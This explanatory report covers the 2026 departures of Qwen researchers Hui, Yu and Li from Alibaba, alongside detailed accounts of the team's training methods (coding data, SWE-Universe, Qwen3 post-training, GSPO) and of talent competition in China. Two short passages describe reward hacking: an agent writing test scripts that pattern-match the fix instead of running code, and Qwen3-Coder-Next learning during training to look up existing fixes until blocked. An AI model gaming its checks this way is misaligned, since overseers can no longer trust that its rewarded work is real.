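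Whether the strategy was working depends on which market figures one uses. Lu cited data from the research firm IDC that gave ByteDance's Volcano Engine 49.2 percent of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025 and Alibaba Cloud 27 percent. Caixin cited another firm, Omdia, which put Alibaba first with 35.8 percent in the same period. The two firms were probably measuring different things. IDC's percentages match its count of tokens that models processed on public clouds, while Omdia measured revenue from AI cloud services more broadly.

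If so, the two sets of figures are fairly consistent. Alibaba earned more from AI customers overall, many of whom rented chips or storage, while ByteDance's models were used more. That is tolerable for a company that wants to sell computing power, but more worrying if customers choose a cloud provider because of its models, and ByteDance kept its own models closed.

These aims were in tension, but there is less evidence that this drove Lin out. In August, the Chinese news site Phoenix summarized a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's open-source strategy had been in some doubt around the time he left, and Phoenix linked his exit to this. Yangqing Jia, a former Alibaba executive who had moved to Nvidia, thought it would be unusual if there had been no friction between openness and business, but called this pure speculation. None of these accounts identifies a model that Lin wanted to publish and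 Alibaba wanted to keep closed.

The dispute also did not clearly set Lin against his boss, Jingren Zhou. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, a translated interview, introduced Zhou as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models, which supports the Caixin Global insiders who credited him with the strategy. Wu also promised in his March 5 email that Alibaba would continue it. A promise made during a crisis is weak evidence on its own, but Alibaba later opened up Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model to that point. Commercial pressure more likely affected Lin indirectly, by giving executives a reason to take closer control of a research team that had set many of its own priorities.

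### Explanations that could also fit Hui

Hui left in January, about two months before the plan to split the team became public. He might have heard about the plan early, but no outlet has reported that he did. Doubts about Qwen3.5 do not explain his departure, since Alibaba had not yet released the model.

The older problems fit Hui's departure better. Qwen's researchers were already short of chips and staff while he worked there, and the question of how to make money from open models was not new either. The reported race with Hoi is a more remote possibility. Hoi had been at Tongyi Lab since September, and 36Kr wrote that Hui had recently worked on robotics, where the two teams overlapped, but Lu's source mentioned only Lin. There is no direct evidence that any of this influenced Hui, and he may have moved to Meta more because of what it offered him than because of anything Alibaba had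 done.

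## Binyuan Hui, coding models and the move to Meta

Hui was about 26 when he left Alibaba, and he had spent most of his career getting language models to write code. Tech Buzz China's *HUI Binyuan (惠彬原)* (2026) describes him as a prodigy who entered university at 15 and interned in the DAMO Academy's dialogue group before joining full-time. Many of his early papers were about turning questions in ordinary language into database queries. He was one of three lead authors of BIRD, a 2023 test of this skill that the Qwen team was still using to grade its models in 2026.

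On his homepage as of April 2025, Hui wrote that his goal was to build models that could program on their own. He thought coding suited reinforcement learning, and he hoped to move on to agents that operate a computer as a person would. He also called himself the initiator of OpenDevin, an open-source platform for coding agents that later became OpenHands.

36Kr, in the translation Willison quoted, called Hui the head of the Qwen-Coder series and said he was responsible for training its agents from pre-training through post-training. It added that he had recently worked on robotics, but gave no details.

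The author lists show that Hui did central work on both Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder-Next. He comes first among 24 authors on the 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder report and shares equal core credit with Jian Yang, Zeyu Cui and Jiaxi Yang. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) names him as one of 20 core contributors, in alphabetical order. The claim that he ran the whole effort rests on 36Kr and LatePost.

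### Choosing what the model reads

The Qwen team makes its coding models by training general Qwen models further on code. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team collected public code in 92 programming languages from GitHub, the main website where programmers share their work, and used simple rules to remove poor-quality files.

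They also wanted tutorials and documentation, which are scattered across the web among much junk. They used small, fast classifiers to filter out unsuitable pages in four rounds. A test model's average score on two sets of short programming problems rose from 41.6 to 46.8 percent over those rounds. Larger classifiers brought no significant benefit, perhaps because superficial features are enough to identify a useful page.

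The final mixture was 70 percent code, 20 percent ordinary text and 10 percent mathematics. Hui and colleagues wrote that this ratio beat mixtures with more code, but their own figures show a much better general model that was slightly worse at programming. Compared with training on code alone, the mixture raised the score on a set of school math problems from 23.8 to 64.5 and lowered the two coding scores by 1.5 and 2 points.

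The team first trained the model on individual files. But larger programs are usually spread over many files, and a function in one may depend on a definition in another. In a second stage, the team therefore joined files from the same repository (a project's complete collection of code) into long documents, with markers for the project's name and the start of each file. This stage used about 300 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens.

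Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder, released in July 2025, on 7.5 trillion tokens and used Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite the data, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team doubled the repository data to about 600 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, and found this data more useful than single files. It again used an earlier model, Qwen3-Coder, to rewrite messy web pages as clean text, which raised one coding score from 54.4 to 63.1.

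### Filling in missing code

Programmers often want a model to complete something in the middle of a file. Take this function, which is missing its third line:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    (missing line)
    return total / count
```

The missing line is `count = len(numbers)`. A model that had read only the first two lines might return the answer straight away, but the last line shows that `count` must be defined first. A language model predicts text from start to finish, so it would normally reach the gap before the code that follows it. Hui and colleagues avoided this problem by moving a piece of a file to the end, with markers to show where each part belonged. The model then read the code on both sides of the gap before predicting the missing piece in the usual way.

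This method can only insert code. If the programmer had mistyped the second line as `sum(number)`, the model could not have corrected it. In *From Completion to Editing*, Jiajun Zhang, Zeyu Cui and colleagues (2026), including Hui and Lin, trained models to quote the passage that needs changing and then write a replacement, so a model can correct the typo as well as supply the missing line. The team used this approach in Qwen3-Coder-Next, where it worked better than a conversational version of the older method.

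### From running code to rewarding it

The team used an earlier model to write extra training examples for Qwen2.5-Coder. Because a model can write code that looks right but does not work, the team ran each example and kept only those that executed. This is a weak test, because a function that returns the wrong average can still run without an error.

In the later stages of training, an automated system wrote tests and checked whether the code passed them. The results helped determine which of two answers was better, and the model learned to prefer that one. When code was too complex to test in isolation, another language model chose the better answer. In 2024 the team collected these comparisons in advance, so the tests did not yet score new answers the model produced during training.

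By 2025 the team was using reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. A coding agent has to find the relevant files, edit them, run the program and respond to errors, so each training attempt needs a working copy of a real project. The Decoder reported that Alibaba built a system for Qwen3-Coder that could run 20,000 such environments at once.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Hui co-authored, explains how the team made these tasks in bulk. They started from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project. For example, a programmer might fix a calendar program that skips February 29 and submit the fix with a test for leap years. A language model first separates the fix from the test. An agent then installs the program and writes a script that checks whether the bug is still there. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the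 fixed code.

An agent can cheat at this stage by writing a script that searches the file for the corrected line. Such a script can distinguish the two versions without running the program, but it would reject a different solution that worked equally well. A second model therefore inspects each script and rejects those that do not execute the code. Letting the agent revise scripts that fail these checks raised the share of usable environments in a held-out sample from 82.6 to 94 percent.

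Chen and colleagues derived 807,693 tasks from 33.3 million pull requests. They created roughly the same number by inserting bugs into working programs. During reinforcement learning, the model receives the bug report and the faulty code, and the script's result determines whether its solution earns a reward.

The accuracy of the rewards depends on the scripts. Chen and colleagues found that some bug reports were ambiguous and some tests did not match the problem described. They built another agent to identify bad tasks, but it agreed with human judgments only 78.7 percent of the time. Some of the training therefore probably rewarded wrong solutions or penalized correct ones.

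For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team removed tasks that were too easy, along with failures that taught the model little. It deducted points for malformed commands and for failing to finish within a set number of steps. During training, the model's average attempt grew from 50 to 130 steps. The model also learned to look up existing fixes instead of working them out, until the team blocked the routes it was using.

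The team trained four specialist models, including one for websites and one for repairing software, and then trained a single model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, to reproduce their skills. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it needs relatively little computation for its size. It solved about 71 percent of a standard set of real GitHub bugs, close to the scores of much larger open-weight models at the time and roughly seven points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

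This way of working is an example of the integration that Lin argued for. The team first trained the model on recordings of agents solving a set of tasks, then used the same tasks for reinforcement learning. Hui could plan both uses together because he oversaw coding from beginning to end. The work also required thousands of cloud machines in addition to the chips that trained the model, so a shortage of computing power would have been a particular problem for a coding team.

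### The evidence that he joined Meta

The evidence that Hui went to Meta is weaker than the evidence that he left in January. LatePost named Meta as his new employer. Yicai Global, Lu and the machine-written summary of Caixin Global's profile of Lin later did the same without giving a source, so all of them could be relying on LatePost.

eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Tech Lead Steps Down After Major Model Push* relayed a TechCrunch report that Hui had changed his X profile to "formerly MTS @Alibaba_Qwen" (MTS stands for member of technical staff). The quoted words indicate that he had left Qwen but do not mention Meta, and TechCrunch could not tell when he had changed the profile.

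A few searches found no statement from Hui or Meta confirming the move. The claim is still likely to be true. LatePost had good sources that week, since its date for Lin's resignation matched what 36Kr found separately, and none of these outlets names a different employer.

His role there is less certain. The only source is a Tech Buzz China profile dated June 2026, which lists him as a senior research scientist at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research group. The profile is also inconsistent about his departure, describing him as part of an exodus that followed Lin's exit but dating his move to January. FAIR would be a plausible place for him, since Jade Yu, a researcher there, describes using reinforcement learning to train Meta's Muse models to program, which is close to what Hui did at Alibaba. Her page also places FAIR within Meta Superintelligence Labs, so a report that Hui had joined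 the larger organization would not contradict the profile.

His publications don't settle whether he moved in January. *SWE-Universe*, published in February 2026, lists him under Alibaba, and the report on Qwen3-Coder-Next followed in March. Neither casts much doubt on a January move, because papers often appear after an author has changed jobs and usually list the author's employer at the time of the work. *SWE-Universe* was still the newest paper on Hugging Face's *Binyuan Hui* page in June. In August, the only 2026 paper under his name in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, was the one on replacing code, which he wrote with Qwen colleagues.

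Neither list includes any work he has produced at Meta. Both lists are incomplete, and some of Meta's work never becomes public, so it is too early to judge what the company gained by hiring him.

### Who took over the coding team

Lin took over the coding models after Hui left. He was already running the rest of Qwen, so he may have meant the arrangement to be temporary. He was advertising coding jobs in late February, but LatePost did not say, in the report that Geopolitechs translated, whether Hui's old job was among them.

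When Lin resigned, the coding team lost its second head in about two months. LatePost reported that Dayiheng Liu then oversaw it temporarily in March, alongside his other duties. Liu already knew the work, having co-written the 2024 report and *SWE-Universe* and contributed to Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Kaixin Li also left the team. Li, Hui and Lin were three of the 20 core contributors to Qwen3-Coder-Next. The March reports of departures named none of the other 17, although some could have been among the younger researchers whom 36Kr mentioned without naming. Zeyu Cui and Jiaxi Yang, who had shared the core credit with Hui in 2024, were on the 2026 list. However, the list does not reliably show who was still employed at Alibaba, since it includes Hui and Mouxiang Chen, a Zhejiang University researcher who had worked on *SWE-Universe* as an intern.

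Alibaba kept the collection of tasks and the system for running them, so Hui's successors did not have to rebuild them. His group had also published much of its method, so Meta could have read about it without hiring him. The group published less about its failed experiments, and someone who had worked on Qwen's coding models since the beginning would have known about many of those.

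## Bowen Yu, post-training and the move to ByteDance Seed

Yu joined Alibaba in 2022 through Alibaba Star, a campus recruitment program, and spent nearly four years turning pre-trained Qwen models into the versions that people talk to, which Alibaba labels Chat or Instruct. Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026) credits him with leading this work and notes that the Chat models repeatedly made the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers.

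His doctoral research was on information extraction, using a computer to pull facts out of ordinary text. *Exposing a thousand questions, Yu Bowen joins ByteDance* (2026), a machine-translated news report whose title translates Qwen's Chinese name literally, describes how he recast the task as a graph problem. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris" contains two facts about Curie, and a graph can link her name to both cities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences gave him its President's Award.

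Yu's own ideas are hard to separate from his team's. The main Qwen3 paper lists him among 60 core contributors in alphabetical order, which shows only that he was closely involved. A 2025 paper on reinforcement learning is better evidence, because he is one of two corresponding authors among its twelve authors.

### The four stages behind Qwen3

The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training intended to produce a single model that could either reason at length before answering or answer at once. Alibaba had previously offered separate models for each. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training.

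The first stage, the "cold start", introduced the model to long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science with answers that a computer could easily check, such as "How many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7?" (128). An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, filtered out those that turned out to be hard to check and those it could solve without step-by-step reasoning. Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team discarded any that were wrong, repetitive or obviously guessed. Where QwQ-32B kept failing, human annotators judged the answers.

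The team trained Qwen3 on a small selection of the surviving solutions. They kept this stage short so that the model would learn the basic pattern of reasoning but still have room to improve on it later.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 new problems, each with a way to check the answer. The problems had to be as hard as possible without being beyond the model's ability. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. By comparison, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes more than a million examples for supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers. Reinforcement learning can work with far fewer problems because the model attempts each one many times.

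A model that reasons at length about everything is slow and expensive to use, so the third stage also taught it to answer directly. The team trained it on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. The stage-two model generated the reasoning examples, which helped it keep the skills it had just learned. The other examples covered a wider range of requests, including translation, creative writing and role-play. Users could then switch modes by adding a short flag to a message.

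This stage also enabled the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, which the team had not trained it to do. If the reasoning reached a length limit set by the user, software could interrupt it with an instruction to answer immediately.

The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with three sources of reward. Fixed rules checked features such as a response's format. When the team had a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the response against it. For open-ended tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a wedding toast, a separate model trained on people's preferences gave the score. The team also trained the model to use tools over several turns, with feedback from working software.

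The team tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are its scores with reasoning switched on:

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Qwen's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Recognizing questions based on false claims (Qwen's own test) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
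| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The last two stages made the model a much better assistant but slightly worse at math and programming. The team suspected that training on so many general tasks had weakened its specialized skills, and accepted the loss. A head of post-training has to make many such choices, which affect how good a model seems to its users.

The order of the stages was public knowledge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 followed much the same pattern, in which the model first imitates good answers and then improves through reinforcement learning.

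### How large models taught small ones

Putting every size of Qwen3 through four stages would have been expensive. For six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, the team instead used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher". This also mattered commercially, because small models account for much of Qwen's lead in downloads.

In the first phase, the teacher models generated answers and the student model learned to reproduce them. This gave the student basic reasoning skills, but because it learned only from the teachers' texts, it had no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

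In the second phase, the student wrote the answers. At each step, training compared its probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. Suppose the student is answering the question about multiples of 7, has counted 142 below 1,000, and now needs to subtract the 14 with fewer than three digits. If the student gives the word "subtract" a probability of 20 percent and the teacher gives it 70 percent, training moves the student's probability toward the teacher's.

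The team compared this distillation method with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, using only mathematics and programming problems. Both runs began from a model that had completed the first phase and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). Distillation raised it to 74.4 and took 1,800 GPU hours. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning gives a single score for a whole answer, while a teacher provides information at every token. The saving depends on already having a good teacher, and the 1,800 hours do not appear to include training one.

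Distillation also seems to have extended the range of problems the student could solve. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved 90.0 percent of the AIME problems at least once. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, while distillation raised it to 93.3 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

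Qwen reused the method in models that handle more than text. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for a model that also processes sound and images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that distilling vision-language models with text alone improved their reasoning about images too. Someone who had led post-training for text would therefore already know much of what a visual team needed.

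### A steadier form of reinforcement learning

Yu was a corresponding author on *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which addresses how reinforcement learning on a large model can suddenly fail. The paper reports that some of the team's models collapsed during training and often could not recover, even when the team went back to an earlier copy and changed the settings. It attributes the collapses to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method the team had used in the second stage of Qwen3, and proposes Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) to replace it.

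In both methods, the model first writes a group of responses to one question, and each response gets a score. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the response's advantage. If two of four responses are correct, those two have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

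The difficulty is that the model changes while it learns from a batch. To use the chips efficiently, engineers generate many responses at once and then update the model on them several times, four times per batch in these experiments. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO is meant to correct for this at each token by dividing the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the old one. Zheng and colleagues argued that this correction works only when averaged over many samples. GRPO has just one sample at each position, so they argued that the correction adds noise, which builds up over long responses.

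GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

$x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the response and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. The top of the fraction is the response's probability under the updated model, and the bottom is its probability under the model that generated it. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the exponent turns the fraction into an average ratio per token. Without the exponent, long responses would produce much more extreme ratios than short ones.

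Suppose a response has four tokens and an update changes their probabilities like this:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Weight in GRPO | Weight in GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.11 |

*Invented figures, before either method applies its limits.*

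The probability of the whole response rises from 0.036 to 0.054, a ratio of 1.5, whose fourth root is about 1.11. Although the first and fourth tokens belong to the same response and share the same score, GRPO would give the first more than twice the weight of the fourth, while GSPO weights them equally.

Both methods also use clipping, which ignores changes that have already passed a set limit. In the Qwen experiments, GSPO dropped a good response from an update once its ratio rose above 1.0004, and a bad one once its ratio fell below 0.9997. For a 1,000-token response, a ratio of 1.0004 means the whole response has become about one and a half times as likely.

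The instability was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which include Qwen's largest. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128. Zheng and colleagues found that each update changed about 10 percent of the experts this model used for the same response. A token's probability could therefore jump even when the probability of the whole response had barely changed.

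Their earlier fix was to record which experts the old model had used and make the updated model use the same ones when calculating the ratios. This worked but took extra memory and communication between chips. GSPO did not need this fix and may also let engineers skip some repeated calculations, which would have helped a team short of computing power.

In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO improved the model faster than GRPO did for the same amount of computation, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. The team then used GSPO for later Qwen3 models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Alibaba also credited it with stabilizing the training of Qwen3-Next.

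The paper's explanation of why GSPO works is less well supported than its results. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two versions of the method on mathematics problems, one of which kept the clipping but did not weight responses by the ratio. The two learned at nearly the same rate. The benefit may therefore come mostly from clipping whole responses, although this was a preliminary experiment on one model.

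*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that GSPO obscures which steps earned the reward, because it gives every token in a response the same ratio. Zheng and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and described a variant that can give individual tokens different advantages. Researchers outside Alibaba's original project still found the basic method useful a year later. *ACLArena* (2026) describes using it throughout the training of AI agents.

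### The evidence that Yu joined ByteDance

On March 12, about a week after Yu left Alibaba, Chinese media reported that he had joined ByteDance Seed to lead post-training for visual models and multimodal interaction. ByteDance had not replied to Sina Technology's request for confirmation when Sina published its story. A day later, KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* said that Yu had "reportedly" joined, but also called the job his first confirmed role since leaving, although ByteDance had not answered KrASIA's questions either. DIGITIMES also attributed the news to Chinese media. All of these articles may be based on one original report.

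Tech Buzz China still placed Yu at Seed in June. Its profile says he joined on March 12, which is the date of the news reports, so it may have relied on them. Neither Yu nor ByteDance appears to have confirmed the move since then, and no prominent paper or model appears to have been credited to him at Seed.

Yu still probably moved to ByteDance Seed, since no outlet named a different employer and the job suited his experience. ByteDance Seed's *Multimodal Interaction & World Model* describes a team working on models that can interpret charts and video and operate software from what is on the screen. Such models need much the same post-training as Qwen's.

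It is less certain whether Yu still had the same job by the end of the year. TMTPost's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a November article on Seed's internal politics, reported that in August Seed had absorbed its vision-language department into its language-model organization and reduced it to a data unit. Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* reported that Seed had also divided post-training into two departments. Yujia Qin, who had joined in 2024 after his doctorate, ran the one for office work, programming and agents, and Wenjia Zhu, a ByteDance veteran, ran the one for conversation.

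Neither outlet mentioned Yu when reporting these changes. He may have moved into one of the new departments, kept a smaller role in visual models or left ByteDance. Alibaba was reorganizing its model teams by function when he left Alibaba, and ByteDance did something similar five months later.

### Chang Zhou and non-compete agreements

Chang Zhou, Qwen's former technical lead, had left Alibaba for ByteDance before Yu, in 2024. TMTPost reported that ByteDance recruited him with annual pay of at least 10 million yuan, and that more than ten former Alibaba colleagues came with him. Alibaba then brought an arbitration case accusing him of breaking a non-compete agreement. Caixin Global's machine-written summary also mentioned the case, but neither outlet reported how it ended.

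China's Labor Contract Law allows these agreements only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. They can last no more than two years after the employee leaves, and the former employer must pay monthly compensation throughout. An employee who breaks the agreement owes whatever damages the contract specifies. The employer must take the dispute to labor arbitration before going to court.

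If the contract has no compensation terms, an employee who has kept to the agreement can generally claim 30 percent of their average monthly pay from their last year in the job, paid each month. Someone who earned 100,000 yuan a month would get 30,000 yuan a month, or 720,000 yuan over two years. That is less than a tenth of what Chang Zhou reportedly earned at ByteDance in one year. An employee who broke the agreement might also owe damages, but a rival determined to hire them could offer to cover those.

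The arbitration does not seem to have done lasting damage to Chang Zhou's career. At ByteDance he first led work on multimodal interaction, then took over image and video generation in 2025. According to a June 2026 item in *字节Seed*, DoNews' index of stories about the unit, he also gained control of robotics. Yu was reportedly hired to work in Zhou's former field, so he may have joined a group run by an old colleague, though none of the reports identified Yu's manager.

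Chang Zhou lost influence in the August reorganization, and by autumn he was reportedly leaving to start a company. On October 26, a person close to ByteDance denied that he had left. Five days later, Z Finance reported that he had, according to Phoenix's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026), and ByteDance had not commented further. TMTPost treated his departure as settled in November, but Leiphone still noted conflicting accounts on December 1.

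None of the reports about Yu mentioned a non-compete agreement. If he did start at ByteDance within about a week, Alibaba may not have had such an agreement with him, may have released him from it, or may not yet have acted on it when the news came out. A dispute could also have gone unreported. Labor arbitration hearings in China are public by default, but they can be closed if both sides agree or if trade secrets are involved, and the press may not notice an open one.

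### Recruiting and pay in 2026

ByteDance had been recruiting from Alibaba for years. *AI人才3次大迁徙* (Xu, 2026) cites headhunters who said that from mid-2023 the company set almost no limit on hiring people who could build foundation models. It asked for members of Alibaba's Tongyi team and two Baidu teams by name. Alibaba mostly recruited graduates and trained them itself, as it had with Yu. This probably made its staff attractive targets, since they already had experience building large models.

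Leiphone, citing LatePost, reported that ByteDance's founder, Yiming Zhang, began meeting frequently in late 2023 with AI researchers, including some who had not finished their doctorates. In 2024 ByteDance started Top Seed, a program that offered outstanding new doctoral graduates at least a million yuan a year.

Seed could also offer a different kind of job. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (Deng and Zhang, 2026) reports that its staff had their own incentive scheme, known as Doubao shares, and that its long-term research group had no performance targets. It also reports that Seed had decided not to train on the outputs of other companies' models, partly because this made it hard to tell whether its own methods were working. That policy would not necessarily prevent Seed from using Yu's experience of distillation, since Qwen's small models were distilled from Qwen's large ones.

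The timing also favored Yu, because companies competed harder for post-training researchers after DeepSeek's R1 drew attention to reasoning models in early 2025. One of Xu's headhunters estimated that demand for pre-training specialists had fallen 30 to 40 percent from its peak, and said few of them wanted to switch. Recruiters sometimes tried to hire whole teams.

Yu's move was one of many. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left large Chinese internet companies, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, in about a year, and top specialists' annual pay reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). Both figures come from the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, as cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which does not explain how Tech Planet decided who was senior.

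The 20 million yuan figure is roughly what a rival had to offer a senior DeepSeek researcher, according to the recruiters Tech Planet interviewed, rather than a typical salary. Core specialists with three to five years' experience at Seed, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI commonly received 10 million yuan or more in cash and equity. Recruiters have an interest in high salaries because their fees usually depend on them. A senior corporate recruiter told Xu that stock made up more than half of core technical staff's pay at large companies, so much of that pay depends on the share price.

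Seed was losing people too. Tech Planet cited a Jiemian News report that nearly 70 specialists had left in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent, where many worked on infrastructure and data. DoNews carried what is almost certainly the same report on April 10, but gave the total as more than 70. The figure therefore mostly covers the year before Yu is said to have arrived, although ChinaTechNews still presented it as the past year's total in December. Seed had between 1,000 and 1,500 people, according to Leiphone and Caixin, so it lost about 5 to 7 percent of them. That is not very high for such a competitive field, though the departures would matter more if the people leaving were unusually important.

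ByteDance responded partly by making its stock options more generous. But Wenhao Huang, who led the evaluation of Seed's models, had left by early November and was expected to start a company, according to Phoenix's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026). Some of Seed's engineers made the opposite move to Yu's, joining Alibaba's Tongyi Lab to work on reinforcement learning and infrastructure.

ChinaTechNews reported that by late 2026 companies strongly preferred people who had joined a leading AI lab straight from a top university and worked on projects from beginning to end, and Yu fit that description. He had nearly four years' experience when he left Alibaba, which would put him in the group that commonly earned 10 million yuan or more. No outlet has reported what ByteDance paid him.

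## Kaixin Li, the Singapore plan and the less senior researchers

Li was the least senior of the four, and he may never have been a permanent employee. On his homepage, last updated with news in September 2025, he described himself as a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore and a research intern at Qwen, supervised by Hui. By March 2026, 36Kr was reporting that he had a doctorate from that university, according to the translation Willison quoted. He may have graduated and taken a staff job in between, or 36Kr's report or the software translation may not have distinguished between studying for a doctorate and having one.

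If Hui left in January, Li had already been without his supervisor for about two months when Lin resigned.

### His work on Qwen's models

36Kr called Li a core contributor to Qwen3.5, the vision-language models and the coding models. Author lists confirm the last two. Besides Qwen3-Coder-Next, he worked on Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model that Alibaba released in September 2025. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists him among its 64 core contributors, along with Hui, Yu and Lin, so all four had worked on that model a few months before the first of them left.

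The list is alphabetical and doesn't show who did what, but Li wrote on his homepage that he was responsible for Qwen3-VL's coding abilities, which a vision-language model needs, for example, to turn a picture of a web page into code that reproduces it. That was a large responsibility for an intern, and the only evidence for it is his own account.

The evidence for his part in Qwen3.5 is thinner. It comes from 36Kr, and Alibaba does not seem to have published an author list for the main Qwen3.5 models. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model that also handles sound. Li is not among its 38 core contributors, but neither is Lin, who ran the whole team, so Li's absence is weak evidence that he did not work on Qwen3.5.

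Li had earlier written one paper on training models to edit existing programs and another on testing models with programming problems that included pictures. He writes on his homepage that a conference rejected the first despite three scores of four out of five.

### Finding a button on a crowded screen

An AI agent that operates a computer usually works from screenshots. To crop a photo, it has to know that the program has a crop tool and then find that tool on the screen. Researchers call the second step grounding. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of grounding in professional software. None of its eight authors listed Alibaba as an employer.

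The test has 1,581 screenshots, each with one instruction. They come from 23 programs, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, and from the Windows, macOS and Linux desktops. People with at least five years' experience of a program took its screenshots, during their ordinary work where possible. They pressed a shortcut key to capture the screen, drew a box around a control and immediately wrote an instruction for it. At least two annotators then checked that each instruction matched only one control.

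Earlier tests had often used screenshots cropped to a small area, which made the controls look bigger. In ScreenSpot-Pro the average target covers 0.07 percent of the image, compared with 2.01 percent in the older ScreenSpot test. On a 4K display, 0.07 percent is a square about 76 pixels wide. But many models shrink an image before they process it. The first Qwen vision-language model worked with images of 448 by 448 pixels. At that size the same target would be roughly 12 pixels wide, hardly enough to tell one toolbar icon from another.

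A model gets a point if the spot it chooses falls inside the box. Clicking at random would hit about one target in the whole test. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, found 0.8 percent of the targets, or about 13, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B found 1.6 percent. The best result was 18.9 percent, from OS-Atlas-7B, a model made for this kind of task. It found 28.1 percent of the targets that had text, but only 4 percent of the icons that had no text label. Li and colleagues suggested that the icons in professional software seldom appear in the web data used to train most models.

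Much of the difficulty came from the size of the image. The simplest remedy was to crop the image to a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around the model's first guess and run the model again on the crop, which raised OS-Atlas-7B's score to 40.2 percent. With a 512-pixel square the score was only 25.1 percent, because such a small crop removes useful context and is more likely to leave out the target.

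Cropping doesn't help when the first guess is far off. In one example, the instruction was to delete a file or folder, and the model chose a file tab in a programming window in the background. Li and colleagues therefore proposed a search method called ScreenSeekeR. GPT-4o first predicts which parts of the screen are likely to contain the control and what might be next to it, since a "delete" button is often near a "new" button. OS-Atlas-7B locates those areas, and the search continues inside the most promising one. In the example, the search narrowed to the open file manager, then to the bar at the top of its window, and then to the right button.

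ScreenSeekeR scored 48.1 percent without further training. GPT-4o could hardly ever point to a control itself, but it had evidently learned a good deal about where programs put them.

| When | Model or method | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.8% |
| Early 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.6% |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B with ScreenSeekeR | 48.1% |
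| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight | 52.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
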